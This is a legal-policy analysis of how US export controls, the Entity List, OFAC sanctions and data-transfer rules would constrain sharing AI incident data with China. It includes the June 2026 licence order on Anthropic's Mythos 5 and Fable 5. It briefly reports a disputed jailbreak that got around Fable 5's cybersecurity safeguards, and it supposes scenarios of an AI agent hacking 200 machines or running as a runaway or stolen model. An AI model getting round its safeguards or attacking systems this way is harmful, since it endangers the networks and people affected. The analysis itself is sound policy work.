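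The status of model weights is less clear. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most powerful closed models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* states that BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025. But *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the entry as "currently not enforced", and Mayer Brown also refers to a non-enforcement policy. The accounts probably differ because BIS announced the rescission in a press release, whereas deleting an entry from the regulations requires a formal notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. It is therefore safer to describe the control as unenforced than as repealed, and exporters who rely on non-enforcement risk BIS reversing its position.

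### Hacking tools and the exclusions for cyber incidents

Many serious AI incidents will also be cyber incidents, for which the EAR have special rules. These rules centre on "intrusion software", which roughly means software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run.

The special controls cover the equipment and software that generate, command or deliver intrusion software (ECCNs 4A005 and 4D004), but not intrusion software itself. They also cover technology under ECCN 4E001, meaning the know-how for developing intrusion software or for developing, producing or using that equipment and software. BIS calls everything these controls cover "cybersecurity items".

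Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company through an unknown software flaw and takes over 200 of its machines. An American engineer can generally send a description of the flaw, and even the code that exploits it, to the Chinese firm that made the software. If she also sends a copy of the program the agent used to control the machines, she is probably exporting a cybersecurity item.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on these controls in 2013, and BIS proposed American rules in 2015. BIS received almost 300 comments (Federal Register, 2022), and many commenters feared that the rules could cripple legitimate security research. American negotiators went back to the group, which changed the text in December 2017. BIS put the revised controls into effect in March 2022 and made further changes that May.

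The renegotiated text excludes two activities from the technology controls:

- Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for getting it fixed, for the purpose of fixing it.
- Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a cybersecurity incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

Under a note to ECCN 4E001, reproduced in Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022), the controls on both kinds of know-how "do not apply" to these activities. The recipient might be a network administrator, a software developer or a computer emergency response team. Someone who only wants to study the attack does not qualify as a recipient, although the separate rules on fundamental research may help.

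#### Chinese government recipients

It is less clear whether these exclusions cover know-how that an American sends to the Chinese government. The BIS guidance seems to settle the matter by stating that exporters need a licence for exports to government end users in Country Group D, which includes China, even for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

However, that sentence comes from an answer about exporting cybersecurity items. Elsewhere in the same guidance, BIS explains that know-how exchanged for these two purposes is not a cybersecurity item and would likely be classified as EAR99. On that reading, an American company could explain to China's national incident team how an attack worked and how to stop it, but would need a licence to send the attacker's control program. This reading fits the regulations better than a blanket ban does. Still, a company lawyer who has to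 decide quickly might rely on the blunter sentence and stop the company from sharing anything.

For the tools, the answer depends on an exemption called License Exception ACE, short for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* treats Chinese recipients in very different ways:

| Recipient in China | Know-how for fixing a flaw or handling an incident | Tools that control intrusion software |
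|---|---|---|
| A private company's security team | No licence | No licence if the purpose is disclosure or incident response |
| Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies | No licence | No licence |
| Ministries, police, the national incident team and state research institutes | Probably no licence, but BIS's guidance is unclear | Licence needed |
| State-controlled telecoms companies, airlines and railways | Probably no licence, but BIS's guidance is unclear | Licence needed |

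A Chinese public hospital is in the second row because the rule excludes civil medical institutions from its definition of a government end user. A telecoms company counts as part of the government if the state holds 25 percent of its voting shares or can appoint most of its board. This threshold is low for China, where the state controls all the main networks.

The exception does allow some transfers to the police and national incident teams of Group D countries that are also in Group A:6. Israel and Taiwan are in both groups, but China is not in A:6. American officials have therefore already judged such transfers useful in an emergency and decided not to extend them to China.

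An exporter also cannot use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item to interfere with computer systems without their owners' permission. A Chinese company may have to report a flaw to its government, so the exporter would need to consider who else might receive the item.

Whether an exchange needs an export licence can depend on who attends. BIS gives the example of a security professional who trains the incident team of a corporate partner in a Group D:1 country, a category that includes China. The training initially needs no licence, but that changes when a few of that country's officials and consultants who work for its government plan to attend, if the trainer might release cybersecurity items to them. A joint call during an AI incident could raise the same problem if a Chinese regulator joined partway through.

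One company complained to BIS that exporters would have to check a researcher's government ties before talking to her, which would discourage cross-border cooperation. BIS replied that the control was narrow enough to make this acceptable. That is probably true of a planned sale, but it is less convincing when an American engineer has twenty minutes to find out who employs the security expert they are talking to.

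### Arms-export rules

The State Department runs a stricter regime for military items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which take precedence over the EAR where they apply. BIS warns in its cybersecurity guidance that exploits for offensive military use may fall under the ITAR. Berkeley Lab's summary of the ITAR lists classified information about defence articles as controlled technical data. The definition excludes general scientific principles, public information and basic descriptions of what a system does.

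The State Department has a policy of denial for China under the ITAR, so it will ordinarily refuse a licence. An American defence contractor could probably tell a Chinese counterpart in general terms that a military drone had malfunctioned, but could not explain the fault in its targeting software. The ITAR are also stricter than the EAR about foreign staff. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the ITAR treat a release to a foreign person as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship, while the EAR count only the most recent. A Canadian engineer who was once a Chinese citizen could therefore join an incident team under the EAR but be barred from its military files.

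Most civilian AI incidents would not involve the ITAR. It is harder to tell when somebody has adapted a commercial model for a weapon, because the company that trained the model may not know which of its logs now describe a defence article.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The special rules for cyber incidents took nearly nine years to negotiate and write, but in June 2026 Commerce imposed a much broader licence requirement on one company in an afternoon. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public rule or comment period.

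The letter went to Anthropic and covered its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 had strong cybersecurity abilities, and Fable 5 was a version of it for the general public, with safeguards meant to block cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

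Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving any foreign person access to it, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality at short notice, so that night it switched off both models for everyone.

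The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not easily judge which side was right.

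Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other was section 744.22 of the EAR, under which BIS can require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries. The letter mentioned China and Russia, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Mayer Brown thought the worry about foreign military intelligence had some basis in fact, but knew of no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person.

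In a document from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members (two from each party) questioned whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. A customer also sued the government on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

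On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models, announcing that a licence was "no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, Anthropic had made several commitments about finding and addressing security problems, according to DW.

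In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had been so quick because BIS does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments for an "is informed" letter, S&P Global (2026) reported. Those departments do review ordinary licence applications, so the government can block an export much more easily than it can permit one.

The order covered models, so it did not stop Anthropic from telling a foreign government about the jailbreak, but it could still have slowed an investigation. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might keep out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem, because many of them are foreign. An AI company that loses part of its safety team on the first day of an incident will take longer to work out what to tell others.

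BIS could write a similar letter about incident data. Section 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 technology, which normally needs no licence for China. A company could therefore need a licence for a technical report that it was free to send the day before.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick's letter treated the use of a model on an American server as an export. This matters for sharing incident data because the simplest way to show a Chinese engineer how a model fails might be to let her query an isolated copy in the United States, without giving her its weights.

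BIS had previously taken the opposite view. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In the cybersecurity guidance, BIS likewise tells a security tester that running software for a foreign client from a server in the United States is not an export.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay reaches the same conclusion from the text. A release has to reveal technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable sees neither its code nor its weights. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. Opponents of the June letter argue that Congress would not need such a law if BIS already had the power. The bill is only modest evidence for this, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to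 remove doubt, and a House vote does not establish the Senate's view.

Commerce could answer that access lets a competitor copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes do that, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison helps foreign users inside the United States more than users in China, because sending object code abroad can still be an export.

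Commerce has a better argument for controlling particular answers. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's output could be technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. If a model explains to a user in Shanghai how to build a tool for controlling intrusion software, there seems to be little reason to exempt the explanation merely because a machine wrote it. But this would justify controls only on dangerous answers, and most people use these models for things like emails and spreadsheets. Under the same argument, an incident transcript that contains such an answer could need its own licence.

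The existing text better supports the traditional view, at least for ordinary use. The lawsuit might have tested that view, but a court probably has little reason to rule now that the controls have been withdrawn. A company that wanted to give Chinese investigators supervised access would therefore have a good legal case, but Commerce recently acted on the opposite theory.

### How BIS decides a licence, and how long it takes

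Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets the timetable for ordinary licences:

1. The exporter applies to BIS and describes the item, the recipient and the intended use.
2. Within nine days, BIS makes its first checks and usually refers the application to the State, Defense and Energy Departments.
3. Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation. If a department does not reply in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.
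4. If they disagree, an interagency committee takes up the case. A department that dislikes the result can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president.
5. The government should decide the application, or send it to the president, within 90 days.

A license review can take longer than the 90-day limit because the clock stops while BIS waits for more information from the applicant or checks the recipient abroad. Reviews averaged about 40 days across all countries in fiscal 2023. In mid-2025 exporters complained that thousands of applications had stalled, including many for China. An exporter can ask for emergency processing, but the EAR do not guarantee an answer within hours.

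BIS returns an application without a decision if a licence exception already covers the export, so a company that applies out of caution might wait several weeks to learn that it didn't need a licence.

Senior officials can move faster when they want to, but Lutnick took two weeks to approve the first exemptions for Mythos 5, even though the dispute had the White House's attention and Anthropic's staff were meeting officials within days. An incident would also be harder to describe in an application, because a licence covers only the items and recipients named in it, and in the first few hours engineers may not know which files they will need to send, or to whom.

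### Transfers by the US government

A company can usually give its incident data to American officials without a licence, because giving information to US citizens inside the country is not an export. If the officials then send the data to China, they are not automatically exempt from export controls, since BIS's definition of a "person" includes government agencies.

They may be able to use License Exception GOV. In its cybersecurity guidance, BIS lists exports made by or on behalf of a US agency among those that need no licence, but the exception's actual conditions are narrower. An agency can use it for its own official purposes, or for a programme with a foreign government that is authorised by law and under the president's control by other means. The incident channel could plausibly be such a programme, though its legal authorisation is open to question because the September agreement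 was only a political understanding. The government's best answer is probably to cite the president's constitutional power over diplomacy, as the Justice Department did in its dispute with Congress over OSTP.

The exception would not override the Wolf Amendment or the ITAR. It is also less useful to a company that sends data directly to the Chinese government after an informal request from a Treasury official, because the company would have to show that it was acting for the US government. Sending controlled data through the two governments may therefore be quicker than having an American company email it to a Chinese ministry, even though it adds a step. For example, the company would probably have to wait for a licence to email a cybersecurity tool, while the Treasury might be able to send the same file that day.

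## The Entity List and sanctions: limits that depend on the recipient

An American company may be free to explain a software flaw privately to one Chinese security firm but need a licence to explain it to that firm's competitor. The usual reason is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, keeps a stricter list of people and companies with whom Americans are barred from almost all dealings. Neither list covers the Chinese government as a whole, so they would rarely block a message sent through the incident channel. They are more likely to restrict sharing with the Chinese laboratories and security companies that might help investigate.

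### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, according to its *Entity List* page. The list now covers many other threats to US security and foreign policy. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides whom to list. To list an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organisation has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

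The committee adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). A single department can therefore keep a Chinese laboratory on the list even if all the others want to work with it.

Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will judge applications. For most Chinese AI organisations on the list, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, which can usually be exported to China without a licence. The review policy is often a "presumption of denial", which means BIS will refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. Some entries have a stricter "policy of denial".

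Exporters also cannot use licence exceptions for a listed organisation unless its entry allows them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*. This removes much of the flexibility that the EAR otherwise offer in a cyber incident:

- An exporter cannot use License Exception ACE to send a cybersecurity tool to a listed company's security team.
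- A US agency cannot use License Exception GOV to send controlled files to a listed laboratory.
- The exclusion for incident response is much less useful, because the know-how it covers will probably be EAR99, which needs a licence if the recipient is listed.

The list restricts exports but does not stop an American from telephoning a listed laboratory, visiting it or reading what it sends. Eric Lowe of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, notes that the list does not ban imports or purely financial transactions (Lowe, in *The “China Threat” Lists Hadn’t Been Talking*). Sending a listed laboratory a bare warning or a published report still requires no licence. The laboratory could send its complete logs to California without American permission, although a detailed technical reply might need a licence.

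Sending the reply through somebody else does not avoid the licence requirement, which applies if a listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. If an American company emails a technical report to a Chinese ministry, knowing that a listed laboratory will analyse it, the laboratory is probably an end user. The requirement also covers re-exports from other countries and transfers within China. For example, a Chinese hospital that lawfully received an American security tool would need a US licence to pass it to a listed contractor. BIS could hardly police this inside China, but an American sender who expected such a transfer would be taking a legal risk.

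### Chinese AI and security organisations on the list

Several of the organisations most likely to handle a Chinese AI incident are on the list.

| Organisation | What it does | Date listed | Main US reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment, chips and AI models | 16 May 2019 | Alleged breaches of US sanctions on Iran |
| Qihoo 360 | Cybersecurity | 5 June 2020 | Risk of supporting military procurement |
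| Inspur Group | Servers and cloud computing | 2 March 2023; six subsidiaries on 25 March 2025 | For the subsidiaries, supercomputers for military use |
| Zhipu and nine related companies | AI models | 16 January 2025 | AI research that helps modernise China's armed forces |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Non-profit AI research | 25 March 2025 | AI models and chips for defence purposes |

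BIS added Qihoo 360 to the Entity List in 2020 (Federal Register, 2020) and Zhipu in 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek have been on the list since October 2019, when BIS listed them, citing surveillance in Xinjiang.

Qihoo 360 is one of China's largest security companies, so it may well see an attack by an AI agent before a ministry does. The Beijing Academy belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that represents China in AI safety discussions abroad. In 2024 the academy helped host a meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" for AI. When BIS listed the academy, it replied that its research was public and that it had taken part in international safety dialogues (Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). This does not really answer the American charge,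 because a laboratory can do both safety research and military work. But the listing makes it harder to send non-public technical details to some of the Chinese researchers with the most experience of discussing AI risks with foreigners.

Other members of the network, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, do not appear to have their own entries, and neither do DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. A sender should still check the list on the day of sharing, since BIS can add names without notice.

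Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on a different list, which the Defense Department keeps under section 1260H of a 2021 defence law for companies it considers Chinese military companies. Lowe dates the addition of Alibaba and Baidu to 8 June 2026. The department may not sign contracts with these companies, but an American engineer does not need a licence to send them EAR99 technology. A busy lawyer who sees "Chinese military company" in a search result might confuse this list with the Entity List.

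A listing can obstruct cooperation between the two governments even when it doesn't prohibit it. In 2020 BIS listed the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Chinese officials complained that this hindered joint work against fentanyl, because the listing also affected China's national narcotics laboratory. The United States removed the institute from the list in November 2023, when Xi met Biden in California and China agreed to resume cooperation on drugs. The listing had not barred the two governments from discussing fentanyl, but China probably used it partly as leverage, and could use the listings of its AI laboratories the same way.

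### Companies owned by listed organisations

In September 2025 BIS extended the licence requirements to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations. This rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, counts indirect stakes and adds together the stakes of several listed owners. The Wire China estimated that it covered more than 20,000 additional companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year on 10 November 2025 under a trade deal with China (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China made a matching extension to its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export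 controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

For now, the restrictions apply only to the organisations and addresses that BIS has listed, as the law firm Fenwick explains. An unlisted subsidiary of a listed company can therefore receive EAR99 technology without a licence. But BIS sometimes lists subsidiaries by name, as it did with Inspur's, and it can tell an exporter that a particular company is acting as a front for a listed one.

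If the suspension ends, an engineer who wants to send a technical report to a security firm in Chengdu will need to check the firm's name against a list and also find out who owns it, who owns its owners, and whether the listed owners' stakes add up to half. Tracing the ownership of a private Chinese company could take days. The short extension also makes it hard to prepare, because a company writing its emergency procedures in December 2026 does not know which rule will apply in mid-January. The two presidents may settle this when they meet in Miami.

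### The exception for work on technical standards

BIS has made one broad exception for sharing technology with listed organisations. It covers work on technical standards, the agreed specifications that let, for example, one company's phone connect to another company's network. Engineers from rival companies write these standards together, so American engineers were already working alongside Huawei's when BIS listed the company in May 2019. It took BIS just over five years to reach the current rule, according to its own account in the Federal Register (2024):

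| Date | What BIS allowed | Which restricted organisations it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | Work on 5G standards, under a temporary general licence | Huawei |
| 18 June 2020 | Release of some low-level technology in standards organisations | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| 9 September 2022 | Release of some software as well, and a broader definition of standards work | Everyone listed under section 744.11, the most common ground |
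| 18 July 2024 | Qualifying standards work, which is now outside the EAR altogether | All organisations restricted under part 744 of the EAR |

The 2020 rule failed because it made an exception only for Huawei, and other listed companies attended the same meetings. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* reports that American firms argued the exception did not reduce their risk enough. The 2022 rule fixed this for most listed organisations, but it did not cover the more than 400 that BIS had added on other grounds since June 2020. An American company still had to work out who was in a meeting and on what legal basis BIS had listed them.

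The final version of the exception for standards work covers technology and software that are EAR99 or that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, plus certain encryption material. The work must concern a standard that is published or that the participants intend to publish. American engineers could use the exception to work with the Beijing Academy on a public format for AI incident reports.

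It is less clear whether they could then use the exception to exchange completed reports. The definition of standards work includes "application" of a standard, so a lawyer could argue that filling in a standard form counts. BIS almost certainly did not intend this, and the argument would not help with more tightly controlled files, such as a tool for commanding intrusion software. Testing the argument for the first time during an emergency would be unwise.

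In comments on the 2022 rule, one organisation told BIS that the restrictions had deprived it of time-sensitive information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. Another commenter warned that large companies on the Entity List might not disclose flaws they discovered if they were excluded. BIS accepted that limits on sharing could harm national security, but it wrote the exemption for standards and did not add one for incidents.

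BIS let listed companies see some low-level technology mainly because it judged that the United States would lose more by giving up its leadership in standards. A similar and perhaps stronger argument could be made for sharing incident data, because a warning can directly prevent harm to Americans. BIS wrote a temporary licence within six days of listing Huawei, but it needed three more rules to produce something that most companies could use. An incident exception drafted on the first day of a crisis would probably have similar gaps.

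BIS also makes a small allowance for safety by letting exporters use licence exceptions to send certain items to listed Indian and Pakistani organisations when the safety of civil aircraft requires it. BIS has therefore accepted that a listed organisation may sometimes need American technology to protect the public, but it has not extended this idea to China or to AI.

### What OFAC sanctions forbid

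OFAC's sanctions restrict almost every kind of dealing. When OFAC "blocks" a company, Americans must freeze any of its property they hold. They also may not provide it with funds, goods or services, or receive them from it. This includes free services. An American engineer who analyses a blocked company's logs as a favour is probably providing a service, and if she asks the company to analyse hers, she is probably receiving one. OFAC can impose civil penalties on people who did not know they were breaking the rules.

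OFAC's 50 percent ownership rule is fully in force, unlike the BIS version, so a company is also blocked if blocked parties own half or more of it.

By March 2025 OFAC had blocked at least five Chinese technology companies over hacking:

- Wuhan Xiaoruizhi Science and Technology, in March 2024, as a front company for China's Ministry of State Security
- Sichuan Silence Information Technology, in December 2024, over an attack on tens of thousands of firewalls around the world
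- Integrity Technology Group, in January 2025, for supporting the hacking group known as Flax Typhoon
- Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, also in January 2025, for its part in Salt Typhoon, a campaign against American telecoms companies
- Shanghai Heiying Information Technology, in March 2025, for its role in selling stolen data

One of these companies could be at the centre of an AI emergency, even though none is an obvious first contact. For example, a stolen American model might be running on the company's servers. The quickest remedy might then be to tell the company exactly what to look for and how to shut the model down, but doing so could be a prohibited service.

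#### Exemptions for information

These sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president cannot use the act to restrict personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or trade in "information or informational materials". Congress added the exemption for informational materials in 1988 to protect books, films and similar works, and later extended it to every format.

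OFAC reads the exemption for informational materials narrowly. It covers works that already exist in full, so an American could send a blocked company a security bulletin she had already published. It does not cover new material she writes for the company or substantial changes she makes on its behalf. It also excludes information subject to certain export controls. Most incident data fit the exemption poorly, because investigators produce them during the incident and tailor them to whoever needs them.

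Courts have sometimes taken a broader view. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, partly because its users were exchanging informational materials. Those users were constantly making new videos, so the rulings are hard to reconcile with a rule that protects only finished works. But a private repair guide for one blocked company looks much more like consulting than like a public video, so the TikTok cases offer only modest support to a company that wants to send one.

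A three-sentence warning is probably lawful under one exemption or the other, although a cautious lawyer could object that any useful warning is "of value". OFAC seems very unlikely to punish anyone for sending such a warning.

#### Licences for official business

OFAC's cyber sanctions rules include a general licence that permits official US government business without anyone having to apply. It covers federal employees, contractors and grantees, so a Treasury official could call a blocked company about a runaway agent. An AI company that made the same call at the official's request would have a weaker claim to be covered, unless it was working under a government contract or grant.

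Anyone else needs a specific licence, and OFAC has no fixed deadline for issuing one and may take months. However, OFAC is part of the Treasury, so if Bessent wanted a general licence for AI emergencies, he would not need to persuade another department to issue it.

OFAC has done something similar for Russia. In December 2016 the United States blocked the FSB, the Russian security service, over cyberattacks. But American technology companies needed the FSB's approval to bring products with encryption into Russia, so in February 2017, about five weeks after the block, OFAC issued a general licence for those dealings. The licence only solved a routine problem with import paperwork, but it does show that OFAC will permit technical contact with a blocked security service when it sees an American interest in doing so.

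### Proposals to restrict federally funded research

A university researcher can currently discuss a dangerous model with a colleague at the Beijing Academy as long as she does not release controlled technology. Several measures from 2026 would restrict the collaboration itself if her work is federally funded.

Lowe describes three actual or proposed restrictions on federal funding. Since March the Defense Department has required recipients of its research funding, including for basic research, to certify that they will not use it to collaborate with organisations on about ten US lists. On 29 May the White House budget office proposed a government-wide grant rule, which Congress has blocked until 11 December. One provision would bar federal funding for any activity with an "entity of particular concern", defined using lists that agencies keep under certain statutes. The National Science Foundation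 then began writing to universities about a similar ban for its own grants.

A draft amendment to the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), would go further by banning federally funded collaboration with any organisation on one of more than a dozen lists, including the Entity List and the Defense Department's list, or with any "individual associated with such an entity". Collaboration would include data sharing, joint projects and most co-authorship. Researchers could still use public data, and papers with at least 25 authors or ten institutions would not count as co-authorship. The draft is dated 16 June and names no sponsor, so it is better evidence of what someone in Congress wanted than of what Congress is likely to pass.

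Under the draft amendment, a safety researcher who privately exchanged test results could commit a violation by either sending or receiving them, even if none of the results contained controlled technology. The ban would also cover Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent because it would extend to the Defense Department's list.

The draft has a better emergency procedure than the Wolf Amendment. The head of an agency could waive the ban for a clearly defined scientific, public health or national security purpose, and would have to notify Congress within 30 days afterward, rather than 30 days beforehand. A researcher would still have to get the agency head's attention, which may be difficult outside working hours.

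### Do companies avoid lawful contact?

The best evidence that these limits discourage sharing comes from BIS, which wrote in its 2024 rule that uncertainty about export controls had led American companies to stop "sharing information and data" in international standards bodies, partly because listed organisations took part (Federal Register). The statement is more credible because a regulator has little to gain by admitting that its own rules had this effect.

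The comments behind it are weaker evidence. BIS received only nine relevant comments on the 2022 rule, mostly from organisations that wanted looser controls. One expected its lawyers to forbid attendance at any meeting where a listed organisation might be present. Others complained about having to check the membership of standards bodies repeatedly, but another said the rule had reduced its workload. BIS did not estimate how many companies withdrew or how much information they withheld.

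Some of this caution was justified. Before 2024, an engineer needed a licence to give unpublished EAR99 technology to a listed company, unless an exception applied. The companies that stayed away were avoiding both lawful and unlawful exchanges, and the comments do not distinguish between them.

A cleaner example comes from the IEEE, a large American association of engineers that publishes technical journals. Soon after BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, the IEEE told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers of unpublished papers. Chinese scientists protested, and some threatened to stop working with its journals. The IEEE asked the Commerce Department about the rule, learned that the reviewing was lawful, and lifted the restriction within days, in early June.

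Some companies would likely refuse lawful contact with a listed Chinese organisation during an AI incident, but the evidence gives little indication of how many. An emergency could make companies more or less willing to make contact. A company whose own systems are under attack has a strong reason to call anyone who can help. But a company that only has information useful to a Chinese laboratory risks a penalty if it shares too much, and it usually risks nothing by staying silent.

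## US rules on personal data, private communications and classified information

The main US rule against sending personal data to China covers only commercial deals, so it probably would not stop an American company from sharing its logs in an emergency. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is a bigger obstacle because it generally bars online services from handing over their users' messages, and its emergency exception covers only disclosure to American authorities.

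Five sets of rules matter here. None is aimed at a model's technical details or weights (kinds 5 and 6), which fall mostly under export controls.

| Law | Incident data it mainly affects | Who can permit a transfer to China |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department's bulk data rule | Logs and transcripts (3), occasionally network indicators (2) | The Justice Department, if three other departments agree |
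| Data broker act of 2024 | Logs and transcripts (3) | No official, but the person concerned can request a transfer |
| Stored Communications Act | Logs and transcripts (3) | The user, by consenting |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Network indicators (2) and software flaws (4) | It forbids nothing, but only Congress can extend its protection to sharing with Beijing |
| Classification rules | Intelligence on who is responsible (7) and some warnings (1) | The president or the head of the agency concerned |

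### The bulk data rule

The Justice Department wrote the rule at 28 CFR Part 202 to stop hostile governments from using ordinary business deals to obtain sensitive data about Americans. It took effect on 8 April 2025. The rule's "countries of concern" are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela (eCFR, *Determination of Countries of Concern*).

The rule also applies to "covered persons". The Justice Department's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, the text of the rule, defines these to include companies based in China, foreign companies that are at least half Chinese-owned in certain ways, foreigners who live mainly in China, and foreigners who work for the Chinese government or a covered company. A Chinese citizen living in the United States is not a covered person unless the department has named her individually. Her employer can therefore let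 her see users' medical transcripts, even though letting her see controlled technology would be a deemed export if she is on a work visa.

Most data fall under the rule only above a certain volume:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 Americans |
| Related biological data, such as large-scale protein analyses | More than 1,000 Americans |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints | More than 1,000 Americans |
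| Precise location, to within 1,000 metres | More than 1,000 US devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 Americans |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 Americans |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | More than 100,000 Americans |

The sender has to add up all the data it has given the same recipient in covered transactions over the past 12 months. If a file mixes several types of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies. The rule covers data even if it is anonymised or encrypted. Two types of "government-related data" have no minimum volume: precise locations within listed sensitive areas, and personal data that the sender markets as being about government employees.

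A large set of chatbot transcripts could easily exceed the threshold for health data, since many people ask chatbots about their symptoms. Network indicators are less likely to be restricted. An internet address on its own does not count as a linked identifier, but a list that matches addresses to named account holders does. An attack that hijacked more than 100,000 American devices could produce a list of that size.

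#### Unpaid transfers

A transfer that is large enough falls under the rule only if it also involves data brokerage or a vendor, employment or investment agreement. The rule prohibits data brokerage with Chinese recipients. Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial deal. The rule also prohibits covered deals that give Chinese recipients bulk human genetic data. Other vendor, employment and investment agreements are "restricted", which means a company may go ahead if it follows security requirements designed to keep identifiable data away from the Chinese party. White & Case (2026) list further duties for restricted deals, including a written compliance programme, a yearly audit and records kept for ten years.

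An unpaid emergency transfer fits none of the four kinds of covered transaction. The Justice Department explains in *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of answers to common questions, that covered transactions must be commercial and involve payment or "other valuable consideration". An American AI company that emails 50,000 medical transcripts to China's national incident team for free is therefore probably outside the rule, even though the rule is meant to keep such data out of Chinese hands.

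The company would have a weaker case if it got something in return, such as the Chinese side's own logs. But in the rule's closest example, an American researcher and a colleague in a country of concern exchange genetic data without payment for several months while they write a paper together. The department does not treat this as data brokerage, even though data flow both ways. In a second example, a university in a country of concern gives an American a grant that requires her to share the data, and the rule does apply. Two companies swapping logs to stop an attack look more like the co-authors than the grant recipient, though competitors would have to avoid adding commercial terms.

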